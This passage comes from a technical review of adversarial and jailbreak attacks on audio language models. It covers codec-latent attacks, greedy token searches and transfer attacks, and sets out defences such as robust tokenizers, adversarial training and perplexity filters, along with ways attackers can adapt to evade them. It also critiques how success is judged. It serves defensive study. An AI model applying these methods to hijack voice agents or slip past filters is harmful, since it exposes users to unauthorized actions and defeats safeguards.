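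SpeechGPT's merging of repeated tokens could also matter, because the published method estimates a gradient for the choice of token but doesn't describe one for merging. The temperature could matter too, because Chen and colleagues use the same one for every model. If the distances between features and centres are much larger or smaller in SpeechGPT, the gradient estimate for SpeechGPT will behave differently.

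An ablation that changed or removed only the gradient estimate would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. Its main ablation tests unfamiliar user instructions on Voxtral-Mini, a continuous-feature model with no quantizer. Clips optimized for one pair of instructions succeeded on new ones 18 to 65 percent of the time, while clips optimized over many instructions succeeded more than 77 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 optimization steps instead of 2,000 for the discrete-token models, which suggests that they found these models harder to attack, but they don't report results at equal steps.

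AudioHijack alters speech by imitating room reverberation instead of adding noise. Its sound-quality results also leave out the three discrete-token models. Across five other models, the altered speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels and a PESQ score of 3.16, compared with 22 decibels and 2.23 for additive noise with a penalty on its size. AudioHijack's figures don't count natural reverberation as distortion, because the reference recording already included it.

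### Changing the sound inside a codec

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes CodecAttack, which uses the codec EnCodec to alter a recording. EnCodec's encoder turns a waveform into a sequence of continuous vectors called a latent, which EnCodec normally quantizes before decoding. CodecAttack adds a small change to the latent and decodes the result without quantizing it.

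If $G$ is EnCodec's encoder, $D$ its decoder and $a$ the original recording, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(D(G(a) + \delta)\big) \quad \text{with every entry of } \delta \text{ between } -\epsilon \text{ and } \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the target model's loss on the decoded audio, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to the latent. The decoder is differentiable, so the gradient runs from the model's answer through the waveform to $\delta$.

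Every candidate is the output of a codec decoder, which restricts the sounds the attacker can use. This restriction is separate from the limit to reachable token sequences, which any attack that optimizes a waveform meets automatically, with or without a decoder. CodecAttack can also produce sounds that EnCodec could never decode from its own tokens, because its altered latent need not match any combination of codebook entries.

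This restriction is mainly meant to make the altered audio survive the lossy compression that phone calls and messaging apps apply. These codecs use most of their bits for the lower frequencies of speech and discard much of the rest. Roh and colleagues found that 88 percent of CodecAttack's added energy lay below 4 kHz, compared with 70 percent for a similar attack on the waveform. Random changes to the latent put 92 to 93 percent of their energy below 4 kHz, so most of this concentration comes from the decoder rather than the optimization.

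Roh and colleagues go further and say that the decoder can't direct a change into the higher frequencies. This is too strong, because about 12 percent of the attack's energy still lies above 4 kHz. Their evidence is the decoder's Jacobian, which describes the effect of very small changes around a particular latent, so it can't establish the limits of what the decoder can produce.

### CodecAttack's success and sound quality

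Roh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the exact target text appeared in the answer. In the bank test, the attacker sought unauthorized actions or disclosures from a voice agent, and in the interview test, a favourable hiring verdict. In the two music tests, the target was a verdict that a track was made by humans or that it matched no copyrighted work. The table gives the success rates on uncompressed audio at the middle of three limits on the latent change. The sound-quality figures are averages over the three models.

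| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank voice agent | 88% | 82% | 44% | 6.1 | 1.69 |
| Job interview, English | 92% | 84% | 36% | 7.3 | 1.73 |
| Job interview, Mandarin | 29% | 21% | 21% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Detecting AI-made music | 98% | 95% | 98% | 3.9 | 1.46 |
| Copyright check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 1.61 |

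The music targets were short verdicts, while the bank targets included strings such as PINs, in which one wrong character counts as a failure. Roh and colleagues suggest that the Mandarin interviews were harder because the system prompt was in English. The rates fell for all three models, but each model's rate is imprecise because there were only 24 Mandarin recordings.

The audio quality is poor by these measures. At 6 decibels, the added sound has about a quarter the power of the original recording, and at 0 decibels it has equal power. PESQ runs from about 1 to 4.6, so 1.7 indicates obvious distortion, though the score was designed for speech and means less for music. The spoken words remained largely intelligible according to an automatic measure. Roh and colleagues say a casual listener wouldn't find the music obviously corrupted, but they report no listening test.

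Smaller changes to the audio sound better but succeed less often. Halving the limit on the size of the change raised the bank recordings' PESQ score to 2.63, but the success rate fell to 58 percent on Qwen2-Audio, 30 percent on Qwen2.5-Omni and 6 percent on Audio Flamingo 3.

In Roh and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2-Audio's bank test, CodecAttack succeeded on 80 to 88 percent of recordings after moderate compression, while the waveform attack succeeded on 22 to 26 percent at a similar signal-to-noise ratio. They conclude that changes to the latent survive compression better. But the waveform attack also reached only 26 percent at the highest bitrate, where compression removes the least, so it may have been weak before any compression. The comparison has no result on uncompressed audio that would rule this out. Optimizing in EnCodec's latent space may be easier at that level of noise.

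All three models that CodecAttack targets take continuous features, so it provides no direct evidence about getting past a language model's quantizer. An attacker would still need an estimate like AudioHijack's against a model such as Moshi.

Roh and colleagues repeated the copyright test on Qwen2.5-Omni with Mimi, the codec that Moshi uses, in place of EnCodec. The success rate on 19 recordings fell from 100 to 37 percent. They note that their way of bypassing Mimi's quantizer also bypasses another layer, so the audio loses information before the attack changes it. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that a model built on Mimi would be harder to attack.

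### Attacking discrete tokens without a gradient estimate

Some single-stage attackers avoid optimizing through the quantizer and rely on transfer, creating the audio with one model and playing it to another. The attack that Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) present in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* needs exact gradients, so they could optimize it only on continuous-feature models. When they crafted a separate attack for each harmful request, at least 46 percent of requests succeeded on every such model they tested.

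They then played audio from eight continuous-feature models to SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, which both use discrete tokens. They began with 50 requests, excluded those that succeeded without an attack, and tried each remaining request ten times.

| Target model | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Share of requests that succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 1.4–5.0% | 9.1–20.5% |
| ICHIGO | 14.8–37.0% | 14.8–37.0% |

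The ranges cover the eight models that supplied the audio. ICHIGO's rates are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that only 27 requests remained and that ICHIGO had complied with the other 23 without an attack. The attacks then succeeded on between four and ten of the 27. ICHIGO was evidently easy to get to comply, and the experiment doesn't include ordinary noise of similar strength as a control, so some of these successes might have occurred with any disturbance to the audio.

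For SpeechGPT, the success rate per attempt is the better guide, because ten attempts give a request ten chances to succeed by luck. That rate is 5 percent or less, so transfer is a poor way to attack SpeechGPT. We can't conclude that SpeechGPT resists single-stage attacks in general, because none of this audio was optimized on it. For example, a change that moves features in Qwen-Audio may not move HuBERT's features across the right boundaries.

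Chen, Song and colleagues did not run either two-stage attack as a baseline. They considered AdvWave difficult to reproduce without public code, and the greedy search too closely tailored to SpeechGPT. Their results therefore do not show how much better a two-stage attack would have done on the same requests.

### What an attacker gains and loses by splitting the problem

The greedy search shows the advantage of two stages most clearly, because it needs only the language model's loss for each candidate. A single-stage attack must backpropagate through the whole language model and then the tokenizer. An attacker with access to the loss usually has access to the gradients too, so the main practical benefit of two stages is lower memory use. A two-stage attacker can unload the language model while recovering the audio, but a single-stage attacker must keep both the language model and the tokenizer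 loaded throughout. With long recordings, AudioHijack needed nearly 90 gigabytes of memory even for the smallest model in its tests.

A single-stage attack may need fewer passes through the model, because one gradient gives the direction in which to change every sample in the recording. AudioHijack takes 3,000 steps with four user instructions per step, or about 12,000 forward and backward passes. The greedy search attack needs either several thousand or several hundred thousand loss computations, depending on what an iteration means.

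A two-stage attack also lets the attacker test the searched tokens directly on the model before synthesizing any audio. If the tokens succeed and the finished audio fails, the fault lies in the second stage, though neither two-stage paper reports this check. A single-stage failure is harder to diagnose. For example, SpeechGPT's low score under AudioHijack could come from the gradient estimate, the merged repeats or the limit on sound changes, and the final success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

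A two-stage attack searches for tokens without considering which ones audio can produce, then tries to correct every wrong token during recovery, whether or not it affects the answer. An attacker who optimizes the waveform directly can leave alone the token changes that don't affect the answer and concentrate on those that do. However, the gradient at the quantizer is only an approximation, so a step that lowers the estimated loss can leave the real tokens unchanged or change them for the worse.

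Two-stage attackers may also be able to reuse a recovery method on every model that shares a tokenizer, whereas single-stage audio depends on both the tokenizer or encoder and the language model. Chen and colleagues took clips that worked on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and tested them on Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The clips succeeded 14 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 97 percent on Mistral's hosted version of Voxtral-Mini. Both models take continuous features rather than tokens, so these results are only a rough guide to models that share a tokenizer.

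SpeechGPT is the only model that both the two-stage attacks and AudioHijack have targeted. The two-stage attacks succeeded more often on it, but they were jailbreaks and could make the audio sound much worse than AudioHijack could. A fair test would use the same requests, target responses, noise budget and judge for both kinds of attack. It should also include GLM-4-Voice, where AudioHijack did well and neither two-stage attack has been tried.

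## Defences at the tokenizer and in the token sequence

A two-stage attack fails if the token search finds no sequence that makes the model comply, or if the attacker can't produce audio that yields the sequence. Training the language model to refuse adversarial input makes the search harder, and a filter on the incoming tokens could reject the odd sequences that the search produces. Changing the tokenizer, or processing the audio before it reaches the tokenizer, makes it harder to produce audio that yields the chosen sequence. No published study appears to have tried any of these defences against a two-stage attack, so the evidence comes from related problems.

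### An attack that scrambles tokens

Zhang and colleagues (the team behind *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, not the SpeechGPT team) developed an attack and a defence together. The attack, T-SemAttack, adds noise $\delta$ to a recording $a$ so that its features no longer resemble those of the clean recording. Its main loss is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \cos\big(f_k(a),\, f_k(a+\delta)\big),$$

where each $f_k$ is a feature extractor and the cosine similarity is an average over frames. The four extractors are HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, a discrete tokenizer called S3Tokenizer, and a traditional summary of the sound spectrum. The attacker lowers the sum over 500 steps. A penalty discourages noise that the speech wouldn't mask, and no sample may change by more than about 3 percent of full amplitude.

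At full strength, T-SemAttack changed 99.88 percent of S3Tokenizer's tokens, compared with 56.12 percent for Gaussian noise of equal energy. The attacker had access to S3Tokenizer's gradients, so the first figure applies to a tokenizer that the attacker knows.

The Gaussian figure also shows that many tokens can change while the words stay recognisable. In the same experiment, a HuBERT speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 10 percent with Gaussian noise and 193 percent with T-SemAttack. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because it counts inserted words.)

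T-SemAttack scrambles the content rather than steering the model towards chosen tokens, so a tokenizer that withstands it could still be open to a two-stage attack.

### ROSETok

The defence, ROSETok, is a tokenizer that uses the architecture of the DAC codec, with nine codebooks per frame. To make ROSETok-Base, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to about 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech and trained the network to rebuild the clean recordings. They also used distillation, training the encoder to produce features for each noisy recording close to those that a frozen Whisper encoder computed from the clean one. They then made ROSETok-AAF by fine-tuning ROSETok-Base for 2,000 steps on 2,000 recordings altered with T-SemAttack, again with the clean recordings as the reference.

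*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a tokenizer built to resist ordinary noise, which serves here as a baseline. The table compares the tokenizers on clean speech, speech with Gaussian noise and speech altered by T-SemAttack. The reconstruction columns give STOI, an automatic measure of intelligibility (higher is better). The command columns give a small language model's score at recognising the intent of short spoken commands.

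| Tokenizer | Reconstruction: clean | Noisy | Attacked | Commands: clean | Noisy | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.830 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before quantization | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.592 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after quantization | As above | As above | As above | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
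| ROSETok-Base | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.842 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok-AAF | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.903 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

Fine-tuning on attacked speech raised the score on attacked commands by 15.5 points. It lowered the score on noisy speech by 3.6 points and barely lowered the score on clean speech. Noise training may hurt ordinary users more. In a smaller training run, the version trained without noise scored 69.3 on clean commands, compared with 61.1 for the noise-trained version, though the noise-trained version did far better on noisy commands (60.0 against 11.4).

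The attacker didn't adapt to ROSETok. The noise came from the same four extractors throughout, and ROSETok-AAF had already trained on that kind of noise. Someone with ROSETok's weights could optimize against its encoder and would probably do more damage. The comparison with StableToken may also favour ROSETok, because StableToken's encoder started as a copy of Whisper's, which was one of the four extractors.

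A bigger gap for two-stage attacks is that ROSETok's command scores come from its continuous features before quantization. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of ROSETok's tokens change under attack. They say they aim to preserve the meaning of the features rather than the exact tokens, since a model may still understand speech after many tokens have changed. That goal is sensible for transcription, but an attacker who needs particular tokens might find them just as easy to reach.

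A developer also cannot install ROSETok in an existing model without retraining. SpeechGPT, for example, learned embeddings for 1,000 specific units, so a new tokenizer would mean training the language model on speech again.

### Stability can also help the attacker

StableToken is designed more directly to keep tokens the same. Five branches each turn a frame's feature into 13 bits, and a majority vote on each bit decides the token. If three branches each get a different bit wrong, most branches have the wrong token, but every bit still has at least four correct votes, so the final token is right. During training, a minority of branches receive a noisy version of the recording, and a loss pulls every branch towards the average of all five.

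Under six kinds of ordinary noise, StableToken's average unit edit distance (edit distance as a percentage of sequence length) was 10.2 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for HuBERT with 500 clusters, 31.1 percent for GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer and 53.4 percent for Mimi. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports another tokenizer with roughly half the edit distance of its baselines. Both results are for noise that nobody optimized. They may be of little use for predicting how a tokenizer performs under attack, since StableToken fell from 95.4 with Gaussian noise to 35.0 under T-SemAttack.

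To see what stability would do to audio recovery, suppose that a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ in the audio moves a frame's feature by at most $\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert$. A stable tokenizer has a small $\kappa$. If the feature starts at distance $d$ from the region of its target token, the attacker needs

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{d}{\kappa}.$$

If the attacker then gets the feature into that region, at distance $m$ from the nearest boundary, any later disturbance smaller than $m/\kappa$ leaves the token unchanged. Halving $\kappa$ doubles both this limit and the minimum change needed to reach the region, $d/\kappa$. With $d = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, for example, reducing $\kappa$ from 10 to 5 raises the minimum change from 0.05 to 0.10, which might exceed the noise budget. It also raises the disturbance that the finished attack can withstand from 0.01 to 0.02.

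A stable tokenizer could make it harder to synthesize audio that matches the attacker's tokens, but it could also preserve those tokens once matched, for instance when a messaging app compresses the audio. Roh and colleagues make a similar point about codecs, which preserve changes made in their own latent space.

The starting distance $d$ may shrink too. Small flaws in the sound cause many of the token errors in a vocoder's first rendering, so a tokenizer that ignores such flaws would leave fewer tokens to correct. Which effect is larger probably depends on the target sequence. A stable tokenizer should help the attacker if the sequence resembles speech, because the vocoder's first rendering should already give nearly the right tokens. If the sequence is babble, there may be no speech-like sound that produces it, and a tokenizer that responds mainly to speech content could be very hard to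 push toward those tokens.

StableToken's vote doesn't prevent steering by itself. Its 65 branch bits (13 in each of five branches) are the signs of 65 linear functions of one feature vector with 1,280 entries. As long as the functions are linearly independent, any chosen set of signs can be produced by some feature vector. The hard part is finding audio that the encoder maps to that vector, and an attacker with the weights can search for it by following gradients through the encoder.

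Researchers could measure the balance without a language model. They could use an optimizer to turn the same recordings into chosen token sequences on several tokenizers, and compare how much noise each tokenizer required. They could then compress or shift the successful clips and count how many of the chosen tokens remained.

### Processing the audio first

It takes less effort to keep the tokenizer unchanged and alter the audio before tokenization, for example by compressing it or removing noise. Small changes in sound or timing can change many tokens, so this might stop a carefully matched recording from producing the tokens the attacker chose.

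Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested this idea on speech recognisers by passing attacked recordings through a neural codec before transcribing them. The attacker aimed for any wrong transcript and at first did not account for the codec. Without a defence, a faint attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3 to 38.5 percent. Mimi with 32 codebooks lowered it to 8.9 percent, and EnCodec and DAC with six codebooks to about 11 percent.

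Codecs with an intermediate number of codebooks seemed to protect best, presumably because they removed much of the noise and kept most of the speech. Prescott and colleagues then let the attacker optimize through the codec. The attack was fairly weak when it used the straight-through estimator, and the defence still looked good. But codecs with an intermediate number of codebooks largely lost their advantage when the attack used a weighted mixture of codebook entries, similar to AudioHijack's gradient estimate. A defender who had tested only the first two attacks would have overrated the codec.

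A two-stage attacker can adapt just as simply. If $P$ is the processing step, the attacker looks for audio that satisfies

$$T(P(a)) = I^*$$

instead of $T(a) = I^*$. This needs a gradient or an estimate for $P$, but no new token search. A defender could vary the processing at random, in which case the attacker would need audio that works for most of the variations. That should be harder, though nobody seems to have measured how much harder for chosen tokens.

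These defences reduce sound quality and cause recognition errors for ordinary users. Against a second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, the same faint attack raised the error rate only to 10.1 percent. MP3 compression at 8 kilobits per second did more harm than the attack, raising the rate further to 17.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with AudioPure, which adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model. For one recogniser, AudioPure cut the error rate under T-SemAttack from 104 to 22 percent, but it raised the rate for speech with ordinary Gaussian noise from 3.9 to 8.7 percent.

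### Adversarial training

The token search works because some inputs make compliance likely even after safety training. Adversarial training searches for such inputs while the model is still learning and teaches it to refuse them. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, applied this method to two models that joined a speech encoder to FLAN-T5, a family of text models from Google. The language models had 800 million and 3 billion parameters.

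For a harmful spoken question $a$, the training procedure first adjusts the audio towards a compliant answer $r_{\text{comply}}$:

$$\delta^* \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(a+\delta,\, r_{\text{comply}}).$$

It then updates the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the same audio leads to a refusal:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_\theta(a+\delta^*,\, r_{\text{refuse}}).$$

One round of this alternates with one round of ordinary questions and helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Alexos and colleagues used 4 hours of harmful speech and up to 150 hours of benign speech, all synthetic.

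The test used an adaptive attacker, who had the defended model's weights and ran a new gradient attack on that model for each of 66 harmful questions. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model classified as safe after 50 attack steps at the largest step size tested.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6% | 48.5% |
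| Adversarial training, 25,000 benign examples | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| Adversarial training, 50,000 benign examples | 33.3% | 60.6% |
| Adversarial training, all 160,000 benign examples | 19.7% | 71.2% |

With the full benign set, adversarial training made the larger model clearly safer than ordinary safety training did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain, based on 66 questions, is about 6 to 38 percentage points. But when adversarial training used 25,000 benign examples, the same model was much less safe than after ordinary safety training. The smaller model still answered at least two-thirds of the questions unsafely.

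The absolute safety rates are probably too high, because the judge caught only 65 percent of the answers that humans labeled unsafe. If it missed the same share for every model and flagged no safe answers, the larger model's safety rate would be about 56 percent instead of 71 after adversarial training, and about 21 percent instead of 48.5 after ordinary safety training.

Alexos and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refuse harmless questions, which is the main risk for ordinary users. They did measure the relevance of answers, which rose from 83 to 86 percent on the larger model, but only on the attacked harmful questions. Feng and colleagues tested two other defences on ten audio models and found that refusals of benign requests rose from 17 percent to 31 percent with a guard model and to 46 percent with a defensive system prompt. They didn't test adversarial training.

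Both FLAN-T5 models take continuous features, and the attack on them changed the audio only slightly, keeping the signal-to-noise ratio above 50 decibels. A two-stage attacker may instead append four seconds of babble. Training against faint noise may not help against that, so a model like SpeechGPT would need training examples produced by a token search.

A defender could give such examples to the language model as units, without recovering the audio. The search would take most of the computation. Each round of Alexos and colleagues' training needed up to 330,000 gradient steps for 6,600 harmful questions. A greedy search with ten candidates would need about 24 million loss computations for the same questions, even if each iteration updates only one position. The defender always has the gradients, and a search guided by them would probably need fewer loss computations.

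### Screening for improbable units

The units that a greedy search finds seldom resemble speech, so a defender could score each incoming sequence with a model $q$ of ordinary unit sequences. The usual score is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(I) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log q(I_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_{j-1})\right),$$

which is high when the sequence is hard to predict. A filter would block recordings above some threshold. SpeechGPT's developers would have a scoring model at hand, since its first training stage taught it to predict the next unit in audiobooks.

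As far as the published literature shows, no one has tested this defence on speech units. In the closest work on speech, *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) detect attacks from the probabilities that a speech recogniser assigns to its output tokens. Their detector almost perfectly separated attacked recordings from clean and noisy ones, and attacks adapted to evade it needed much more noise. It is unknown whether input units would give an equally clear signal.

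*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter on text worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable prompts. On speech, such a filter might likewise catch the output of a greedy search but miss Voice Jailbreak, which tells a story in ordinary sentences. It could also catch an optimized recording that contains no spoken request.

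A defence should compute perplexity over short windows, because averaging over a long request can hide a short suffix. Suppose ordinary speech has a perplexity of 20 and searched units have a perplexity of 1,000. A request of 150 ordinary units followed by 200 searched units has an overall perplexity of about 187. With only 50 searched units, the overall perplexity falls to about 53, which might pass, while a window over the suffix alone would give 1,000. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses eight-token windows for text, with a threshold that lets through 99.9 percent of benign prompts.

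Even at that threshold, a service that receives a million ordinary recordings a day would block about 1,000 of them. If it also received and caught 100 attacks a day, only one in 11 blocked recordings would be an attack.

The errors would affect some users more than others, because units vary with accent and recording conditions. A model trained on audiobooks would assign low probability to many everyday recordings, and a real car horn might look as suspicious as AdvWave's imitation of one. More stable tokens would probably help, because noise would then do less to make ordinary speech look unusual.

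A filter could also remove the suspicious part of the input and keep the rest. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) does this for text and reports little loss on ordinary language tasks. With speech, a false alarm might delete the end of someone's question, and if a recording contained no spoken request, the filter would have nothing to keep.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the token search:

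$$\min_I\; \mathcal{L}(I) + \mu \log \text{PPL}(I),$$

where $\mu$ sets how strongly the search prefers probable units. In text, this kind of adaptation works well. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that a perplexity filter separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but that adapted suffixes scored well below the natural prompts. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) likewise found that published perplexity filters aren't sufficient on their own against suffixes that resemble ordinary instructions.

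For speech models, adapting the attack to the filter could make audio synthesis easier. Tokens in a speech-like order are more likely to come from some real sound, and a vocoder trained on speech should reproduce them with fewer errors. The filter would then make the token search harder but reduce token mismatch, so a fair test would have to run the adapted attack through to finished audio.

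## What the success and sound-quality figures can be compared on

On SpeechGPT, the greedy search succeeded on 89 percent of requests and AdvWave on about 60 percent. These rates don't show which attack is stronger, because the researchers used different requests, allowed different changes to the sound and judged SpeechGPT's compliance differently. The method of judging alone can change a success rate by 40 percentage points.

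### Refusal phrases and judge models

Kang and colleagues score each attack by checking for refusal phrases and by using a judge model. The two scores are close on SpeechGPT but far apart on Llama-Omni, even for unmodified requests.

| Attack on Llama-Omni | Success by refusal phrases | Success by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 0.928 | 0.523 |
| GCG, read aloud | 0.955 | 0.546 |
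| BEAST, read aloud | 0.938 | 0.523 |
| AutoDAN, read aloud | 0.957 | 0.242 |
| AdvWave | 0.981 | 0.751 |

At least 210 of Llama-Omni's 520 answers to plain requests must have contained no refusal phrase, even though the judge decided they didn't comply. If the judge was always right, the phrase list wrongly counted at least 85 percent of the answers that didn't comply as successes. The same calculation for SpeechGPT gives a minimum of about 1 percent, so no fixed correction can convert between phrase-list scores and the judge's scores.

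Llama-Omni seems to rarely use the usual refusal phrases, but it often gives unhelpful answers. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model only agreed that a harmful task was possible with machine learning.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. AutoDAN ranks second when scored by refusal phrases but last when scored by the judge model, well below plain requests. AdvWave leads plain requests by 5 points on the refusal-phrase score and by 23 on the judge model's score.

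On GPT-4o, the prompt-rewriting version of AdvWave instead scored higher by the judge (0.994) than by refusal phrases (0.891), so at least 34 of the 330 answers contained a listed phrase and still counted as harmful. A model can apologise or add a warning and still comply with the request. Fang and colleagues check only how an answer begins, while Kang and colleagues look for refusal phrases anywhere in it, so the two tests can give different results for the same answer.

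A phrase list can also miss a large drop in an attack's effectiveness. When Fang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-Omni, they stopped each run once the geometric mean probability of the target response's tokens reached a chosen threshold.

| Average token probability at the stop | Success by refusal phrases | Success by judge model | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 87% | 257 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 66% | 139 |
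| 0.7 | 92% | 32% | 75 |

AdvWave stops at a loss of 0.1, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.9 per target token if the loss is averaged over those tokens. Two attacks with different stopping rules could have almost the same success rate when responses are checked for refusal phrases, but very different rates when a judge scores them.

### Judging by hand

Ma and colleagues judged answers mostly by hand, which has the advantage that a person can recognise an empty answer. The drawback is that their test has only 60 questions, so chance alone leaves a range of about 16 points around their success rate of 0.89. AdvWave's 520 requests narrow the range to about 8 points, but a larger test doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every similar answer.

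Manual verdicts also depend on the rule the raters follow, and Ma and colleagues don't publish one or report whether two raters agreed. Their printed example of a success lists generic steps. Feng and colleagues tell their judge model to count vague or high-level information as a failure, and Fang and colleagues require at least one concrete step or detail in LLaMA-Omni's answers. The printed example would be borderline under both rules, so a stricter replication might find a rate below 0.89.

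Feng and colleagues had a judge model classify every answer and four graduate students label 20 answers for each combination of attack and defence. Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and the students' was 0.858, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the model and the students each counted a quarter of the answers as successes, they would have agreed on about 95 percent of the answers.

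Researchers need to check a judge on every model they test. Fang and colleagues used a judge from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, for two Qwen models. They switched to Google's Gemini 3 Flash for LLaMA-Omni because the first judge wrongly counted too many of that model's answers as successful attacks. Kang and colleagues also took their judge from SORRY-Bench, so AdvWave's success rate of 0.751 on LLaMA-Omni may be too high. The success rates for plain requests are similar (0.523 with Kang and colleagues' judge and 0.49 with Gemini), but the Gemini figure comes from a 50-request version of AdvBench, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

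### Three questions about the sound

The sound-quality figures are even harder to compare because they measure different things: whether the audio sounds clean, whether it sounds like the original recording, and whether a listener would suspect an attack.

NISQA, which Ma and colleagues used, addresses the first question, because it rates the finished recording alone. The signal-to-noise ratio addresses the second by comparing the original recording $a$ with the change $\delta$ that the attacker made:

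$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_n a_n^2}{\sum_n \delta_n^2}.$$

A higher ratio of speech power to added-sound power means a smaller change. For TAGO, the attack in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, the average ratio on three models was between 20.65 and 22.45 decibels, so the added sound had less than 1 percent of the power of the speech.

The table compares four hypothetical changes to a clean 10-second recording. The ratios come from the formula, and the other columns give a listener's likely reaction.

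| Change to the recording | SNR | Sounds clean? | Sounds like the original? | Suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of every sample | −6 dB | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace it with the same words in another voice | About −3 dB | Yes | Same words only | No |
| Add a 0.1-second beep as loud as the speech | 20 dB | Except for the beep | Mostly | Perhaps |
| Append two seconds of clearly spoken nonsense | 7 dB | Yes | Until the end | Yes |

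Flipping the sign of every sample gives the lowest ratio, although hardly anyone could hear the difference. The nonsense would probably get a good NISQA score because the speech is clear, but a person following the words would notice it at once. The beep has about the same ratio as TAGO's changes because the formula adds up energy over the whole recording, regardless of where it falls.

AdvWave's stealthiness score mixes the second and third questions. It averages spectral similarity, a human rating and a noise component, $1 - \text{NSR}/20$, but Kang and colleagues don't define the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR). If it is a plain ratio of powers, the noise component is 0.95 for added sound as strong as the speech and 0.9995 for added sound with a hundredth of that power. After averaging, this difference changes the stealthiness score by less than 0.02, though most listeners would find the change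 in sound obvious.

If the suffix has no more energy than the speech and the two spectrograms have a cosine similarity of at least zero, the human rating behind AdvWave's 0.723 on SpeechGPT can't be higher than about 0.72. That would be a respectable result, but it doesn't fit the claim that listeners found the audio "indistinguishable from natural sounds".

A noise budget only limits how much an attack can change each audio sample, so the actual noise has to be measured separately. TAGO's budget was 0.1, but its actual changes were much smaller, partly because it also penalized their total energy. The greedy attack's largest reported budget was also 0.1, but Ma and colleagues don't give a signal-to-noise ratio. In speech with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, noise that always used the full budget would give a ratio of 0 decibels, while smaller changes within the same budget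 can give a ratio of more than 20.

Only listeners can answer the third question. AdvWave's human rating gives lower scores to audio that clearly differs from the original, but a moderator would hear only the attack. A more realistic test would mix attack audio with ordinary noisy recordings and leave out the originals. If listeners flagged 30 percent of the attacks and 28 percent of the ordinary recordings, they could hardly tell the two apart, but the 30 percent alone would make it look as if they had detected some of the attacks.

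### Reporting each stage

Neither two-stage paper comes close to a full evaluation of its attack. Such an evaluation would use the same requests and the same judge to measure success after the token search, after audio recovery and after playback through a loudspeaker, and would include ratings from listeners.

| Measurement | Greedy search on SpeechGPT | AdvWave on SpeechGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the tokens fed in directly | Not reported | Not reported |
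| Token match after audio recovery | Only as a loss value | Not reported |
| Success with the audio file | 0.89 on 60 questions | 0.603 by judge model on 520 requests |
| Success after playback through the air | Left to future work | Not reported |
| Listener ratings | None, only NISQA's predictions | Collected, but published only within an average |

The first row matters most for defenders. Suppose the audio file works on 60 percent of requests. If the tokens work on 95 percent when fed in directly, the attack loses 35 percentage points during audio recovery, and making recovery even harder would be a promising defence. If the tokens work on only 62 percent, the attack loses only 2 points during recovery, and most failures come from the search.

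The greedy search's score in that row is unknown. Ma and colleagues attribute failures to the number of appended tokens and to long target responses, which suggests that they gave up on some searches, but they don't report how many. The algorithm as printed has no iteration limit and stops only when SpeechGPT complies. If they had run it that way, every finished search would have found tokens that work, and all the failures would have come from the audio.

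Token match is easy to report because the attacker already has to run the tokenizer during recovery. An edit distance for each clip would be enough, ideally with separate figures for the spoken request and the appended tokens. A playback test takes more work because it needs a loudspeaker, a microphone and several rooms.

### AdvWave on newer models

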